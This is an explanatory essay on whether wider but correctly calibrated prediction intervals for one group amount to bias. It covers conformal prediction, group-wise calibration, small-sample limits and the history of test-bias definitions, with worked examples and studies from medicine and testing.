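# Unequal Error and Unequal Uncertainty: Does a Wider Prediction Interval for One Group Count as Bias?

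## What is the difference between being wrong about a group and being unsure about it?

A predictive model uses a person's records to estimate something still unknown, such as next year's exam score, a cholesterol level or the chance that a loan will go unpaid. Universities, hospitals, lenders and courts use such estimates. Researchers have asked since the 1960s whether the estimates treat different groups fairly, and most of their answers concern the estimate itself. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that the field still relies mostly on point predictions, which are single best guesses that don't show how far off they might be. A model's guesses can be right on average for two groups but typically much further from the truth for individuals in one of them. Whether that counts as bias is disputed and depends on how bias is defined.

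### One prediction for one person

Suppose a model predicts that a student will score 60 on a test next year, and she then scores 66. The *residual* is the true outcome minus the predicted one, here +6. (Some methods use the absolute residual, which is the size of the miss without its direction.) One residual is weak evidence about a model, because even a good model predicts too high for some people and too low for others. The residuals of a whole group are more useful, and they have two properties that are easy to confuse. Their average is the model's *systematic error* for the group. An average of +5 means that members of the group score five points more than predicted on average, so the predictions run too low, while an average of zero means that the misses cancel out. The *spread* of the residuals is how far they typically lie from their own average, usually measured by the standard deviation.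 Residuals of +15 and −15 have the same average as residuals of +1 and −1, but a much larger spread.

A *prediction interval* expresses that spread as a range that should contain one person's true outcome with a stated probability, say 90%. The software guide *pintervals* (Randahl, Hjort and Williams, 2026), which covers computing such ranges, contrasts them with the better-known confidence interval, which concerns a fixed but unknown quantity such as a group's average score. An analyst with the records of 10,000 students whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 can estimate the group's average to within about 0.16 of a point either way, at 90% confidence, and still have little idea what any one student will score. "Being unsure about a group" is therefore a loose phrase for being unsure about its members one at a time.

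The *width* of a prediction interval is its length, and a wider interval means a less certain prediction. Its *coverage* is the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside it. An interval is *correct* for a group if its coverage within that group equals the stated level. Very wide intervals easily achieve high coverage, since a range from 0 to 100 contains every score on a hundred-point test, so a useful interval is narrow and still keeps its stated coverage. Conformal prediction is a method that sets the width from a model's errors on held-out cases. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that applied researchers sometimes present the method's stated probability as a guarantee for each individual. The probability describes coverage over many people, and coverage can be above the stated level for some groups and below it for others.

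When the outcome is a category, the equivalent of a prediction interval is a *prediction set*, a list of labels that should include the true one with a stated probability. Its width is the number of labels on the list. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a doctor examines a photograph of a patient's skin, and the software returns three possible diagnoses: pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and CTCL, a lymphoma of the skin. For an easier photograph, the set might contain only one label.

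### Two groups with the same average

Suppose two groups of students, A and B, have later test scores with the same mean, 50, and the same standard deviation, 10, so nobody could tell the groups apart from those scores alone. The groups differ in how well the model can predict their scores. The *explained share*, written γ here and R² in many papers, is the fraction of the variation in a group's outcomes that the model's predictions account for. It is 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B. The model may rely on earlier tests, which track later scores closely in A and loosely in B. It makes no systematic error in either group at any predicted value. For example, students with a prediction of 60 later score 60 on average in both groups.

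The widths follow from these figures. Variation here means variance, the square of the standard deviation, which is 100 in each group. Because the residuals are uncorrelated with the predictions, the variance of the outcomes is the variance of the predictions plus the variance of the residuals. The predictions take up γ × 100 of the total and leave (1 − γ) × 100 to the residuals. The standard deviation of the residuals is the square root of what is left:

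residual spread = 10√(1 − γ)

The standard deviation of the residuals is 10√0.2, or about 4.5 points, in A and 10√0.6, or about 7.7 points, in B. If the residuals are normally distributed, 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of zero, so the 90% prediction interval is the predicted score ± 7.4 points in A and ± 12.7 points in B.

A student in A with a prediction of 60 gets an interval from 52.6 to 67.4. A student in B with the same prediction gets one from 47.3 to 72.7, which reaches below the group's average. Over many such students, nine in ten score inside their interval in both groups. The intervals in B are about 1.7 times as wide (the square root of three) because the unexplained share is three times as large, 0.6 against 0.2. The predictions also vary less in B, with a standard deviation of 10√0.4, or 6.3, against 8.9 in A, because predictions based on weaker information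 must stay closer to 50 to be right on average.

Doctors can face the same situation. *Calibrated prediction intervals for polygenic scores across diverse contexts* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of two patients with the same predicted LDL cholesterol, 180 milligrams per decilitre. One patient's prediction interval is ± 40, or 140 to 220, and the other's is ± 10, or 170 to 190. If doctors intervene above 160, the first interval includes values on both sides of the threshold, while the second is entirely above it. Reporting only the predicted level would hide this difference.

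### Three faults under one word

In everyday talk, people call a model "biased" for any of three faults, which the example helps separate. Suppose first that the model's predictions for B were all five points too low. They would be off-centre, and the residuals in B would average +5. Now suppose that the predictions are sound but someone prints group A's margin, ± 7.4, beside every student's prediction. B's predictions are still centred, but only about 66% of B's students score inside an interval that is supposed to contain 90% of them, so the stated confidence is false. The third case is the original one, with a margin of ± 12.7 in B. The predictions are centred and the intervals have the stated 90% coverage, so the only fault is that the intervals are wide.

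Hou and colleagues found all three in a single study. They tested polygenic scores on volunteers in two large health databases, UK Biobank in Britain and All of Us in the United States. These scores add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The diabetes results in the table come from a model that used a genetic score, age, sex, body mass index and ancestry, but not income. The cholesterol results compare the youngest and oldest fifths of the volunteers.

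| Fault | How it shows | Illustration from Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions off-centre for a group | The group's residuals do not average zero | Of people with a predicted diabetes risk near 30%, 32.7% in the lowest income bracket had the disease and 18.1% in the highest |
| Intervals that cover a group less often than stated | Coverage within the group falls below the stated level | One-size 90% intervals for LDL cholesterol covered 93% of the youngest and 86% of the oldest |
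| Intervals that are correct but wide | Coverage matches the stated level and the width exceeds another group's | After correction the intervals covered 90% at every age, with a residual spread about 25% larger for the oldest |

The evidence for the diabetes error is stronger in the highest income bracket than in the lowest. In the highest bracket, the model overestimated risk by about 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.3, which is far too much for chance. In the lowest, it underestimated risk by under three points, with a standard error of 2.0. Chance could explain an error of that size within that one band of predicted risk, although Hou and colleagues report that the model consistently underestimated risk for poorer people. Once they added income to the model, the predictions matched the observed rates in every income group.

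The cholesterol rows describe the same people before and after the margins were corrected. The older volunteers' residuals were more spread out, so a single margin for everyone was too narrow for them and too wide for the young. Fitting the margin to each age removed the false statement of confidence and left the older volunteers with visibly wider intervals. The wider intervals reflect uncertainty that was already there when the printed margins were equal.

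The drop in the explained share, from 18% in the youngest fifth to 11% in the oldest, cannot account for that difference by itself. If cholesterol varied equally in both groups, the formula above would make the oldest group's intervals only about 4% wider, not 25%. The rest of the gap most plausibly comes from greater variation in cholesterol among older people, and Hou and colleagues caution that differences in the variability of a trait contribute to their results. Real groups seldom have equal standard deviations, but Groups A and B do by construction, so the difference in their interval widths comes entirely from the explained share.

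A model can have unequal error and unequal uncertainty at the same time. In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on an American survey of 15,656 people to predict how much medical care each would use, on a logarithmic scale. Among non-white people, 51% used no more care than predicted, compared with 45% of white people, and the researchers conclude that the network overestimated use in the non-white group and underestimated it in the white group. The spread of the residuals also differed, with the middle 90% running from −1.04 to 1.59 for non-white people and from −1.25 to 1.83 for white people. The white group was therefore harder to predict, which shows that the wider interval does not always belong to the minority or disadvantaged group.

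Researchers who find a model less accurate for one group sometimes use this distinction to defend it. Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil (2025), in *Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication*, built a model that forecasts the course of the disease from one sample of spinal fluid. It was less accurate at ranking patients over 70 by how soon they would develop dementia. They write that its predictions for older patients are free of systematic bias but "inherently less precise", and that the model's wider intervals reflect this. Their clearest figures compare patients by education. For the severity of the disease at the outset, the explained share was 0.44 among patients with more schooling and 0.30 among those with less, while the 95% intervals had actual coverage of 96.1% and 93.8%. This is close to the pattern of groups A and B, with a slight shortfall in coverage for the less educated.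 But the table of results by group omits interval widths and average residuals, and without the average residuals a reader can't confirm that the predictions are centred.

Geneticists make a similar distinction. *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* treats two problems separately. Scores are less accurate for people who are genetically distant from the people in the training data, and a group's average score can shift in ways that may not reflect any true difference.

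### Two senses of "bias"

To a statistician, bias is average error. T. Anne Cleary of Educational Testing Service, an American testing company, gave the classic definition of bias for groups in the 1960s. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018), she called a test biased for or against members of a subgroup when it produces "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for them, that is, when the outcome predicted from a line fitted to everyone is consistently too high or too low. Cleary checked for this by comparing admission test scores with college grades at three colleges, and found little evidence of bias. Later and larger studies found that the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn.

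The word "bias" also has a moral sense, in which a biased procedure treats people unfairly. Cleary remarked that the statistical definition may carry a connotation of "unfair", particularly when the prediction is too low. But the two senses can differ. A student whose grades a test overpredicts is subject to statistical bias, and may well gain a college place because of it. In 1966, the industrial psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring without mentioning average error. He said it occurs when people with equal chances of succeeding in a job have unequal chances of getting it.

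Some recent work extends the statistical sense of bias to include false statements of confidence. Romano and colleagues call a set of prediction intervals "unbiased" when its coverage is the same in every group, a standard they name equalized coverage. The model for groups A and B is unbiased in both the original and the extended sense, because its residuals average zero in each group and its 90% intervals contain the true value for 90% of each group.

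A student in B still receives a vaguer forecast than a student in A. Romano and colleagues concede that the difference in interval length might itself be seen as a kind of unfairness. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that rules for handling uncertain predictions can have discriminatory effects under British equality law, even if the rules are neutral on their face. It may also matter whether more data or a better model would remove the extra uncertainty, or whether it is irreducible given the variables on record. The disagreement, then, is about the moral sense of "bias", that is, whether wide intervals are unfair to a group's members when the model's predictions for the group are centred and its intervals are correct.

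## How can a model state its uncertainty correctly for every group?

The fairness of a wide interval is only worth debating if the interval has its stated coverage, and intervals based on a model's own estimate of its uncertainty often fall well short. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, a 2026 study of models that predict how much of the blood thinner warfarin a patient needs, trained five neural networks on the same data, changing only the random seed, and built 90% intervals from the disagreement among them. The intervals contained the right dose for only 24.9% of 1,207 test patients, because the networks' predictions were much closer to each other than to the right dose. Conformal prediction, applied to a different model with the same patients, reached 89.8%.

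### From held-out errors to a margin

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s on. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps when the outcome is a number, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set them out:

1. Divide the records at random into two parts. Train the model on one part and hold the other back.
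2. Use the model to predict the outcome of each of the m held-out people, and note the absolute residual.
3. Sort the m absolute residuals from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up. Here α is the permitted share of misses, 0.1 for a 90% interval. Statisticians call this value the (1 − α)(1 + 1/m) quantile of the held-out residuals.
4. For each new person, report the prediction plus or minus that value.

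Suppose a university holds back 100 students. The position is 0.9 × 101 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91, so the margin is the 91st smallest miss. If a new student comes from the same population as the 100, her miss is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when all the misses are ranked by size. This is the central step of the standard proof, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reproduces. The chance that her miss is no larger than the margin is therefore 91 in 101, or 90.1%. Without the factor 1 + 1/m, the margin would be the 90th smallest miss, and the chance would be 90 in 101, or 89.1%, just under the 90% target.

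This argument holds for any model and any distribution of residuals. The margins of ± 7.4 and ± 12.7 for groups A and B were calculated assuming normally distributed residuals, but a conformal margin doesn't require that assumption. A poor model makes large errors on the held-out cases, so its intervals are wide, but they have the same coverage as a good model's.

### When old errors are a guide to new ones

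The argument requires that the new student could have been any one of the 101. This condition is called *exchangeability*, and it holds if every order in which the held-out cases and the new case might have appeared is equally likely. Random draws from a single population satisfy it. Cases from another hospital or a later year may not, and then coverage can fall far below the intended level.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes such a collapse for models that detect chronic kidney disease. The researchers calibrated prediction sets on one collection of patients and applied them to MIMIC, a database of hospital records. The sets were meant to contain the right label for 90% of patients but did so for only 22% to 25%. One model listed a single label for every patient, so it appeared certain, but that label was wrong about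 three times in four.

It is hard to predict how much coverage prediction intervals will lose when conditions change. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. All eight went through the same change, but their loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%. Standard statistical tests detected a change in the data for every task, but the size of the measured change had almost no relation to the loss of coverage. An operator may therefore know that conditions have changed and still have to wait for actual outcomes to learn whether the intervals are correct.

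### One margin for everyone

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only on average across everyone. *Pooled calibration* runs the four steps once, on the held-out cases of all groups together, and applies a single margin to every prediction. If the groups differ in predictability, this margin is too wide for some and too narrow for others.

In the running example, suppose groups A and B are of equal size and the university holds back a very large number of students. The pooled margin is then about ± 10.4, between the ± 7.4 that A needs and the ± 12.7 that B needs. It covers 90% of all students, but 98% of those in A and 82% of those in B. A student in B is nine times as likely as a student in A to score outside her interval. The printed intervals do not show this difference, because a student with a prediction of 60 gets a range from 49.6 to 70.4 and the same claim of 90%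 in either group.

A's coverage is 8 points too high and B's is 8 points too low. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, state the general rule as a conservation law. Write p for a group's share of the population and ε for its coverage gap, which is its coverage under the pooled margin minus the stated level. With groups numbered 1, 2 and so on,

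p₁ε₁ + p₂ε₂ + … = 0

The law holds exactly for a very large held-out sample, provided that the residuals vary continuously, so that ties don't matter. It holds because overall coverage is the average of the groups' coverages weighted by their shares, and pooled calibration fixes that average at the stated level. If one group's coverage is above that level, lower coverage elsewhere must offset it.

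Overall coverage weights each group by its size, so a small group can fall further below the target. If B were only 10% of the students, most of the pooled residuals would come from A, and the margin would shrink to about ± 7.9. Coverage would be 92% in A and 69% in B. The excess of about two points in A would offset the shortfall of about 21 points in B because A has nine times as many students. Overall coverage would still be 90%, so an auditor who checked only that figure would miss the shortfall in B.

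Gao and colleagues also derived a minimum for the gaps, based on the margin each group would need if it had its own. The standard deviation of the coverage gaps is at least the standard deviation of those separate margins times a factor that depends on how densely the residuals lie between the pooled margin and each group's own. For groups A and B, the minimum is about 5 percentage points, and the actual figure is 8. The gaps come from real differences between the groups, so they would remain even with infinite held-out data.

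How much this matters in practice varies a great deal. Few people would call the gaps in Gao and colleagues' own tests an injustice. At a stated level of 90%, the typical coverage gap was 0.15 percentage points between men and women when a language model guessed people's professions from short biographies. It was 1.5 points across ten genres of text in a language-understanding task. In a set of photographs grouped by the person's apparent age, it was 0.8 points, with coverage too high for the youngest group and too low for the others.

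The warfarin study found larger coverage gaps. Its pooled conformal intervals came very close to the 90% target overall, but coverage was below 90% for every group whose label plausibly referred to Black patients, and only 60% to 69% for the smallest of these groups. Percentages from such small groups are imprecise, but the consistent shortfall suggests a pattern. A second, smaller dataset showed a milder version of it, with coverage of 87.8% for Black patients and 100% for Asian patients.

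Another weakness of pooled margins is that they depend on the mix of groups at the time of calibration. As *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains, overall coverage falls when cases from a harder group become more common. If B grew from half of the students to 80% and the university kept its margin of ± 10.4, overall coverage would drop from 90% to about 85%, even though neither group had become harder to predict.

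### A margin for each group

The obvious remedy is to carry out the third step separately in each group. Statisticians have known this method as Mondrian conformal prediction since the early 2000s, and Romano and colleagues used it to achieve their standard of equalized coverage. Each student's margin comes from the held-out students in the same group. With enough students in each group, the margins settle at ± 7.4 for A and ± 12.7 for B. Their average is just over 10, slightly less than the pooled margin of 10.4. In this example, correcting the coverage in both groups narrows the intervals for A and widens them for B, without making them wider on average.

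The guarantee is the earlier one, applied within a group. If a group has m held-out members, then

1 − α ≤ coverage in the group ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m + 1)

The lower bound needs only exchangeability. The upper bound also requires that the held-out scores have no ties, and it keeps the procedure from reaching its target by making intervals needlessly wide. For a 90% interval and 1,000 held-out members of a group, coverage lies between 90% and 90.1%. The proof repeats the argument about ranks, because a new member's miss is equally likely to take any place among the misses of her own group. A change in the mix of groups no longer undermines the guarantee, since no group's margin depends on how many people belong to the others.

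Group-wise calibration can still fail when the data change within a group. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a form of it across many American hospitals. The gains in the groups chosen for calibration did not carry over evenly to other groups or to individual hospitals. *Improving the reliability of polygenic risk score-based prediction* (2026) applied a variant across ancestries to complications in type 2 diabetes, aiming to miss about 5% of outcomes. The method mostly came close to that target or did better for strokes, but it missed between 6.7% and 11.1% of outcomes for poor kidney function, depending on the population and the exact definition of the outcome.

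The method also requires the analyst to know each person's group when making a prediction. Some laws forbid decision makers to use characteristics such as race or sex, and many organisations never record them. Romano and colleagues accept that their procedure works only where someone has collected the data. In response to the legal concern, they argue that ignoring a characteristic does not protect against discrimination, and that checking whether a model performs equally well for two groups requires knowing who belongs to which.

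So far every member of a group gets the same width, even though some students in B have long, consistent records that make them easier to predict than others. Romano and colleagues therefore combined group-wise calibration with *quantile regression*, which estimates two boundaries for each person instead of a single best guess. These might be the value that 5% of similar people fall below and the value that 5% exceed. The band between them is a first attempt at a 90% interval. Its width varies from person to person, but its coverage can be far from 90%.

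Calibration then corrects the band. Each held-out person gets a score equal to the distance from their outcome to the nearer boundary, positive if the outcome lies outside the band and negative if inside. The analyst takes the usual quantile of these scores within the group and moves both boundaries outward by that amount, or inward if it is negative. If the first band for a student runs from 50 to 70 and the correction for her group is 2 points, her interval runs from 48 to 72. The guarantee is the same as before, however bad the first band was.

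*Joint training* fits one model to data from all groups and calibrates it separately for each, while *groupwise training* fits a separate model for each group. Both satisfy the guarantee, so the choice affects only the width of the intervals. A shared model can use patterns common to all groups, which helps most when a group has few records, while separate models can capture relationships found in some groups but not others.

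### The medical-expenditure study

Romano and colleagues compared these options on the survey of medical care described earlier, with 9,640 non-white and 6,016 white people. Neural networks used 139 features, such as age, health, poverty status and insurance, to predict each person's use of care, a score that reflects visits to doctors and hospitals. The researchers split the data at random 40 times. Each time, they tested the intervals on a fifth of the people and divided the rest equally between training and calibration. This left roughly 3,900 non-white and 2,400 white people for setting the margins.

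They also calibrated the two ends of the interval separately, allowing 5% of outcomes to fall below it and 5% above. This doubles the slack in the upper bound to 2/(m + 1), still less than a tenth of a percentage point in groups of this size. The table gives the averages over the 40 splits for a stated level of 90%.

| Method | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Length, non-white | Length, white |
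|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction, pooled calibration | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.907 | 2.907 |
| Single prediction, group-wise calibration, joint training | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.738 | 3.150 |
| Single prediction, group-wise calibration, groupwise training | 90.3% | 90.1% | 2.764 | 3.182 |
| Quantile regression, pooled calibration | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.530 | 3.081 |
| Quantile regression, group-wise calibration, joint training | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.527 | 3.102 |
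| Quantile regression, group-wise calibration, groupwise training | 90.4% | 90.0% | 2.567 | 3.203 |

The first row shows the fault of pooled calibration in real data. Everyone's interval had the same length and the same 90% label, but outcomes fell outside it for 12.9% of white people and 8.0% of non-white people. Coverage was therefore 2.0 points too high for non-white people, who were 62% of the total, and 2.9 points too low for white people, who were 38%. Weighted by group size, the excess is 1.2 points and the shortfall is 1.1, so the conservation law holds to within rounding and sampling error. Group-wise calibration brought coverage for both groups to within half a point of 90%. It shortened the intervals of non-white people from 2.907 to 2.738 and lengthened those of white people from 2.907 to 3.150.

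These lengths are on a logarithmic scale, so the forecasts are vaguer than they look. In an interval of length 2.738, the upper end is about 15 times the lower end (after adding one to the utilization score, as the researchers did before taking logarithms). For white people, with a length of 3.150, it is about 23 times. The intervals are correct in both groups, but they would be of little use to an insurer trying to predict any one person's utilization.

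Quantile regression came close to equal coverage even with pooled calibration, at 90.5% and 89.4%, probably because its bands were already wider for people who are hard to predict, which left less of the difference between the groups for the margin to correct. This isn't guaranteed to happen with another dataset. Joint training gave shorter intervals than groupwise training in every comparison, but only by about 3% at most, and both groups here had thousands of members.

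Every method that allowed interval lengths to differ gave the white group the wider intervals. Anyone who considers a wider interval discriminatory in itself would have to say that these methods discriminated against white people.

Intervals can also be correct when the predictions inside them are systematically too high or too low. A neural network for the same task produced the earlier finding that 51% of non-white people and 45% of white people had used no more care than predicted. The groups clearly differ, but it is less certain that the network overestimated use in the non-white group. The two percentages describe the median residual. In both groups the large residuals were mostly positive, which raises the average, so the average residual for non-white people could be zero or even positive.

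In either case, group-wise calibration adjusts the interval and leaves the prediction unchanged. It can reach the right coverage by setting the lower and upper ends separately, so that the interval sits unevenly around an off-centre prediction. Anyone who uses the prediction alone still gets the original error.

### What small groups do to the guarantee

The guarantee still holds when a group has few held-out cases, but it is much less useful. A group needs at least nine held-out members to get a finite 90% interval. With eight, the third step requires the ninth smallest of eight residuals, which doesn't exist, so the procedure has to return an infinite margin. The resulting interval satisfies the guarantee because it includes every possible score. With exactly nine members, the margin is the largest residual, so a single unusual case can determine the interval's width for the whole group.

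The guarantee also averages over all the held-out samples the analyst might have drawn, but a university draws one sample and then uses the resulting margin for years. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the coverage from a single sample follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(m + 1) and α(m + 1) when the cases are independent, the scores have no ties and (1 − α)(m + 1) is a whole number. The distribution has mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(m + 2).

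For a 90% interval, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 1 percentage point with 999 held-out members, 3 points with 99 and 6.5 points with 19. With 19 members, the coverage has a 42% chance of being below 90% and an 8% chance of being below 80%. A minority group with 19 held-out members can therefore have an interval that satisfies the theorem but misses one member in five.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same difficulty in engineering, where a designer may want a separate margin for each region of an aircraft but have few simulations for some of them. It offers a guarantee about the one margin actually in use, rather than about the average over all possible margins. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar correction that aims for a stricter level than the stated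 one.

Being more certain of the coverage requires wider intervals. Suppose the university has 99 held-out students in B and wants to be at least 90% sure that coverage there reaches 90%. It must then use the 94th smallest miss instead of the 90th, which the ordinary rule would use. The typical margin in B rises from ± 12.7 to about ± 14.6. The increase comes from the small number of held-out students in B, not from how predictable they are, and more data would remove it.

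Correct coverage is harder to achieve for combinations of characteristics, such as older women from one region, because each combination has fewer members than the groups that form it. Zhou and Sesia (2024), in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, measured the effect in a task with six possible labels. When they calibrated separately for every combination, a sample of 200 produced uninformative prediction sets that contained all six labels. In one of the groups they report, a sample of 2,000 still gave sets with 5.1 labels on average, while pooled calibration gave 1.5. Their method therefore aims for correct coverage only in groups where the model appears to do badly. It produced sets that averaged 1.6 labels in the same group, with coverage of 93.6%.

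Another option is to merge groups whose residuals look similar and set one margin for each cluster. Randahl and colleagues include this option in their software. The exact guarantee then applies to the cluster as a whole, and the coverage of each group within it can be off by an amount that depends on how similar the merged groups actually are.

Using smaller groups cannot extend the coverage guarantee to every individual. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method that guarantees the stated coverage at every exact value of a continuous feature, whatever the data are like, must produce intervals with infinite average length. An exact value such as an income of 31,207.46 practically never recurs, so an analyst can't use the held-out cases to rule out that outcomes at that value are very different from those nearby. The analyst therefore has to choose in advance which groups should have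 correct intervals, and coverage within any of them can still be too high for some members and too low for others.

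## Is a wider but correct interval unfair in itself?

After group-wise calibration, the intervals are equally trustworthy for students in A and B, but they are about 15 points long for A and about 25 for B, so they are less informative for students in B. On one view, the university has done nothing unfair, because it has told every student the truth. On the opposing view, a developer can wrong a group by building a model that predicts less well for its members, even if the developer openly admits the weakness.

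### The argument that stated uncertainty is not discrimination

Romano and colleagues defend equalized coverage in roughly the following way, although they don't set the argument out in steps:

1. Each group receives the same guarantee. A 90% interval contains the true outcome for 90% of the group's members.
2. The width of a correct interval reflects a fact about the evidence, namely how closely the recorded information tracks the outcome in that group.
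3. Hiding this fact, by printing a narrower interval or none at all, would mislead the people who use the predictions.
4. Deciding what to do with a prediction is a separate act, and people can judge it by separate standards.

Therefore a wider interval does not in itself discriminate against the group that receives it.

They write that every group "enjoys identical treatment" and that a long interval "just means that the predictive model can say little". The treatment is identical in that each group faces the same risk that the true value falls outside the interval, but the guarantee doesn't cover how useful the interval is.

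If the university printed A's margin for everyone, it would mislead people. A scholarship committee that relied on that margin would treat guesses about B as much more certain than they are.

Romano and colleagues separate prediction from decision, using an example from Corbett-Davies and Goel, two critics of formal fairness standards. Even if an algorithm correctly estimates a defendant's risk of violent crime at 20%, a court must still decide whether to release him. A cutoff can turn unequal interval widths into unequal chances of selection, but on this view whoever chose the cutoff is at fault.

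The conclusion does not quite follow from these four premises. Someone could accept that B's intervals are correct, that they reflect the evidence and that decisions are a separate matter, and still think it unfair that the university knows so little about B. To rule out that complaint, the defence must also assume that a prediction can discriminate against a group only by being false about its members, either in its central value or in its stated confidence. Most of the disagreement is about this assumption.

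Romano and colleagues do not fully accept that a wider but correct interval is fair. They suggest that intervals of equal length and equal coverage might be "a landmark of truly 'fair' treatment", and that unequal lengths should prompt the user to collect more data. They also think anyone who finds a performance gap between protected groups has to find out why. The developer may have too few records for one group, or researchers may have spent years finding variables that predict well for one group when different variables would have worked better for another. Romano and colleagues want to report the unequal widths partly because decision makers who can see a shortage of information may do something about it.

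Equal length is an awkward benchmark for fairness, however, because an interval's width depends on how much outcomes vary as well as on how good the evidence is. Suppose a third group of students, C, has scores with a standard deviation of 14 instead of 10, and the model explains 0.8 of the variation in C, the same share as in A. The 90% margin in C is then ± 10.3, about 40% wider than A's ± 7.4. To make C's intervals as short as A's, the university would need records that explained 90% of the variation in C. Under an equal-length standard, it would therefore need better information about C's students than about A's to treat the two groups fairly.

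### How test developers treated unequal precision

Psychologists who study tests had a method for detecting unequal precision before they had a definition of bias. Gulliksen and Wilks (1950), in *Regression tests for several samples*, asked when an analyst may regard the results from different groups as essentially the same. In their method, the analyst first checks whether the standard error of estimate, which is the residual spread around the regression line, is equal in every group. If it is, the analyst checks whether the lines are parallel, and if they are, whether they coincide. Groups A and B would fail the first check because their residual spreads are 4.5 and 7.7 points, a difference far too large for chance with even 100 students in each group.

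The definition of bias that came to dominate the field, from Cleary's *Test Bias* (1966), covers only consistent errors of prediction, not their spread. Cleary found no significant difference between the regression lines for Black and white students at two colleges in the eastern United States. At a third, in the southwest, the lines differed and the admission test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so she concluded that the test was slightly biased in their favour there. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that she used analysis of covariance, which in its usual form assumes equal residual spread in every group and then compares the slopes and heights of the lines. A difference in spread would have hindered that comparison, but it would not have counted as bias.

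By Cleary's definition the model for A and B is unbiased, but only because it treats the groups separately. Suppose scores on the earlier test have the same mean and spread in both groups. A student who was one standard deviation above average on that test should get a prediction of 58.9 in A and 56.3 in B, because earlier and later scores correlate less strongly in B. If the groups are the same size, a single regression line fitted to both would predict 57.6 for either student, which is 1.3 points too low in A and 1.3 points too high in B. For students one standard deviation below average, the errors are reversed. Unequal precision can therefore produce systematic error at particular scores even when the errors cancel out across each group.

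When the equations differ between groups, the regression definition requires a separate equation for each, as Cole explains in *Bias in Selection*. Using separate equations removes the systematic errors in the university's predictions but leaves the unequal spread. Cole was uneasy about this result because members of the less predictable group can still lose out when an institution selects the applicants with the highest predictions.

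Cleary's definition is tolerant of weak tests more generally. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Darlington showed in 1971 that her criterion, if it holds in every group, fixes the correlation between test scores and group membership (they add that the variables must be normally distributed):

correlation of test with group = correlation of outcome with group ÷ correlation of test with outcome

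In Darlington's example, the outcome has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership. A good test, with a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, satisfies Cleary's criterion if its correlation with group membership is 0.25. A poor test, with a correlation of only 0.4 with the outcome, satisfies it if its correlation with group membership is 0.5. The poor test counts as unbiased by this definition even though it separates the groups much more sharply than the outcome does.

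In 1985, *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a set of guidelines from American professional bodies, brought standard errors of estimate back into the discussion of selection bias. A passage reproduced in *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* warns of biased selection if slopes, intercepts or standard errors differ between groups and an institution still interprets a given score in the same way for everyone. The next sentence of the *Standards* mentions only slopes and intercepts as signs that a test predicts differently for the groups. On the most natural reading, the bias comes from ignoring unequal precision. An analyst who prints a separate margin of error for each group interprets the same score differently for each, as the guidance asks, so the guidance favours the view that a wider but correct interval is not unfair in itself.

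*Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* also examines how often precision differed in practice. It reports a committee's review of 72 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, an American employment test. Each study had at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority employees, and together they covered 18,213 people. The outcome was usually a supervisor's rating, and its average correlation with the test was 0.19 for nonminority employees and 0.12 for Black employees. The residual spread was larger for Black employees in 40 studies and smaller in 32, a split that could easily arise by chance, although the lower correlation might lead a reader to expect a larger spread in nearly every study.

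The committee explained that both correlations were very low, so the residual spread depended almost entirely on how much the ratings themselves varied. The formula for residual spread confirms this. With correlations of 0.19 for nonminority employees and 0.12 for Black employees, the test explained about 3.6% and 1.4% of the variation in ratings. If ratings varied equally in both groups, the intervals for Black employees would be only about 1% wider, so someone who judged fairness by interval width alone would find almost nothing wrong with the test. Yet it explained roughly two and a half times as much of the variation among nonminority employees, and the committee thought the low correlations raised serious questions about the test's validity for Black employees.

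### Why the best model need not perform equally

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that a model with the best possible performance for every group will not generally perform equally well across them. They examined the common practice of measuring a model's performance group by group and treating any gap as a sign of unfairness. Their results concern yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has a disease. The best model for such outcomes gives each person the true probability of the outcome, given the information on record.

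Suppose that a disease affects half of the people with a certain risk factor and 5% of the people without it, whichever group they belong to. The best model gives each person one of those two probabilities. In a group where 80% of people have the risk factor, most predictions are no better than a coin toss, and the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0) is 0.21. In a group where only 20% have it, the average is 0.09. This gap arises even though the model applies the same rule to everyone and every prediction is as good as the records allow.

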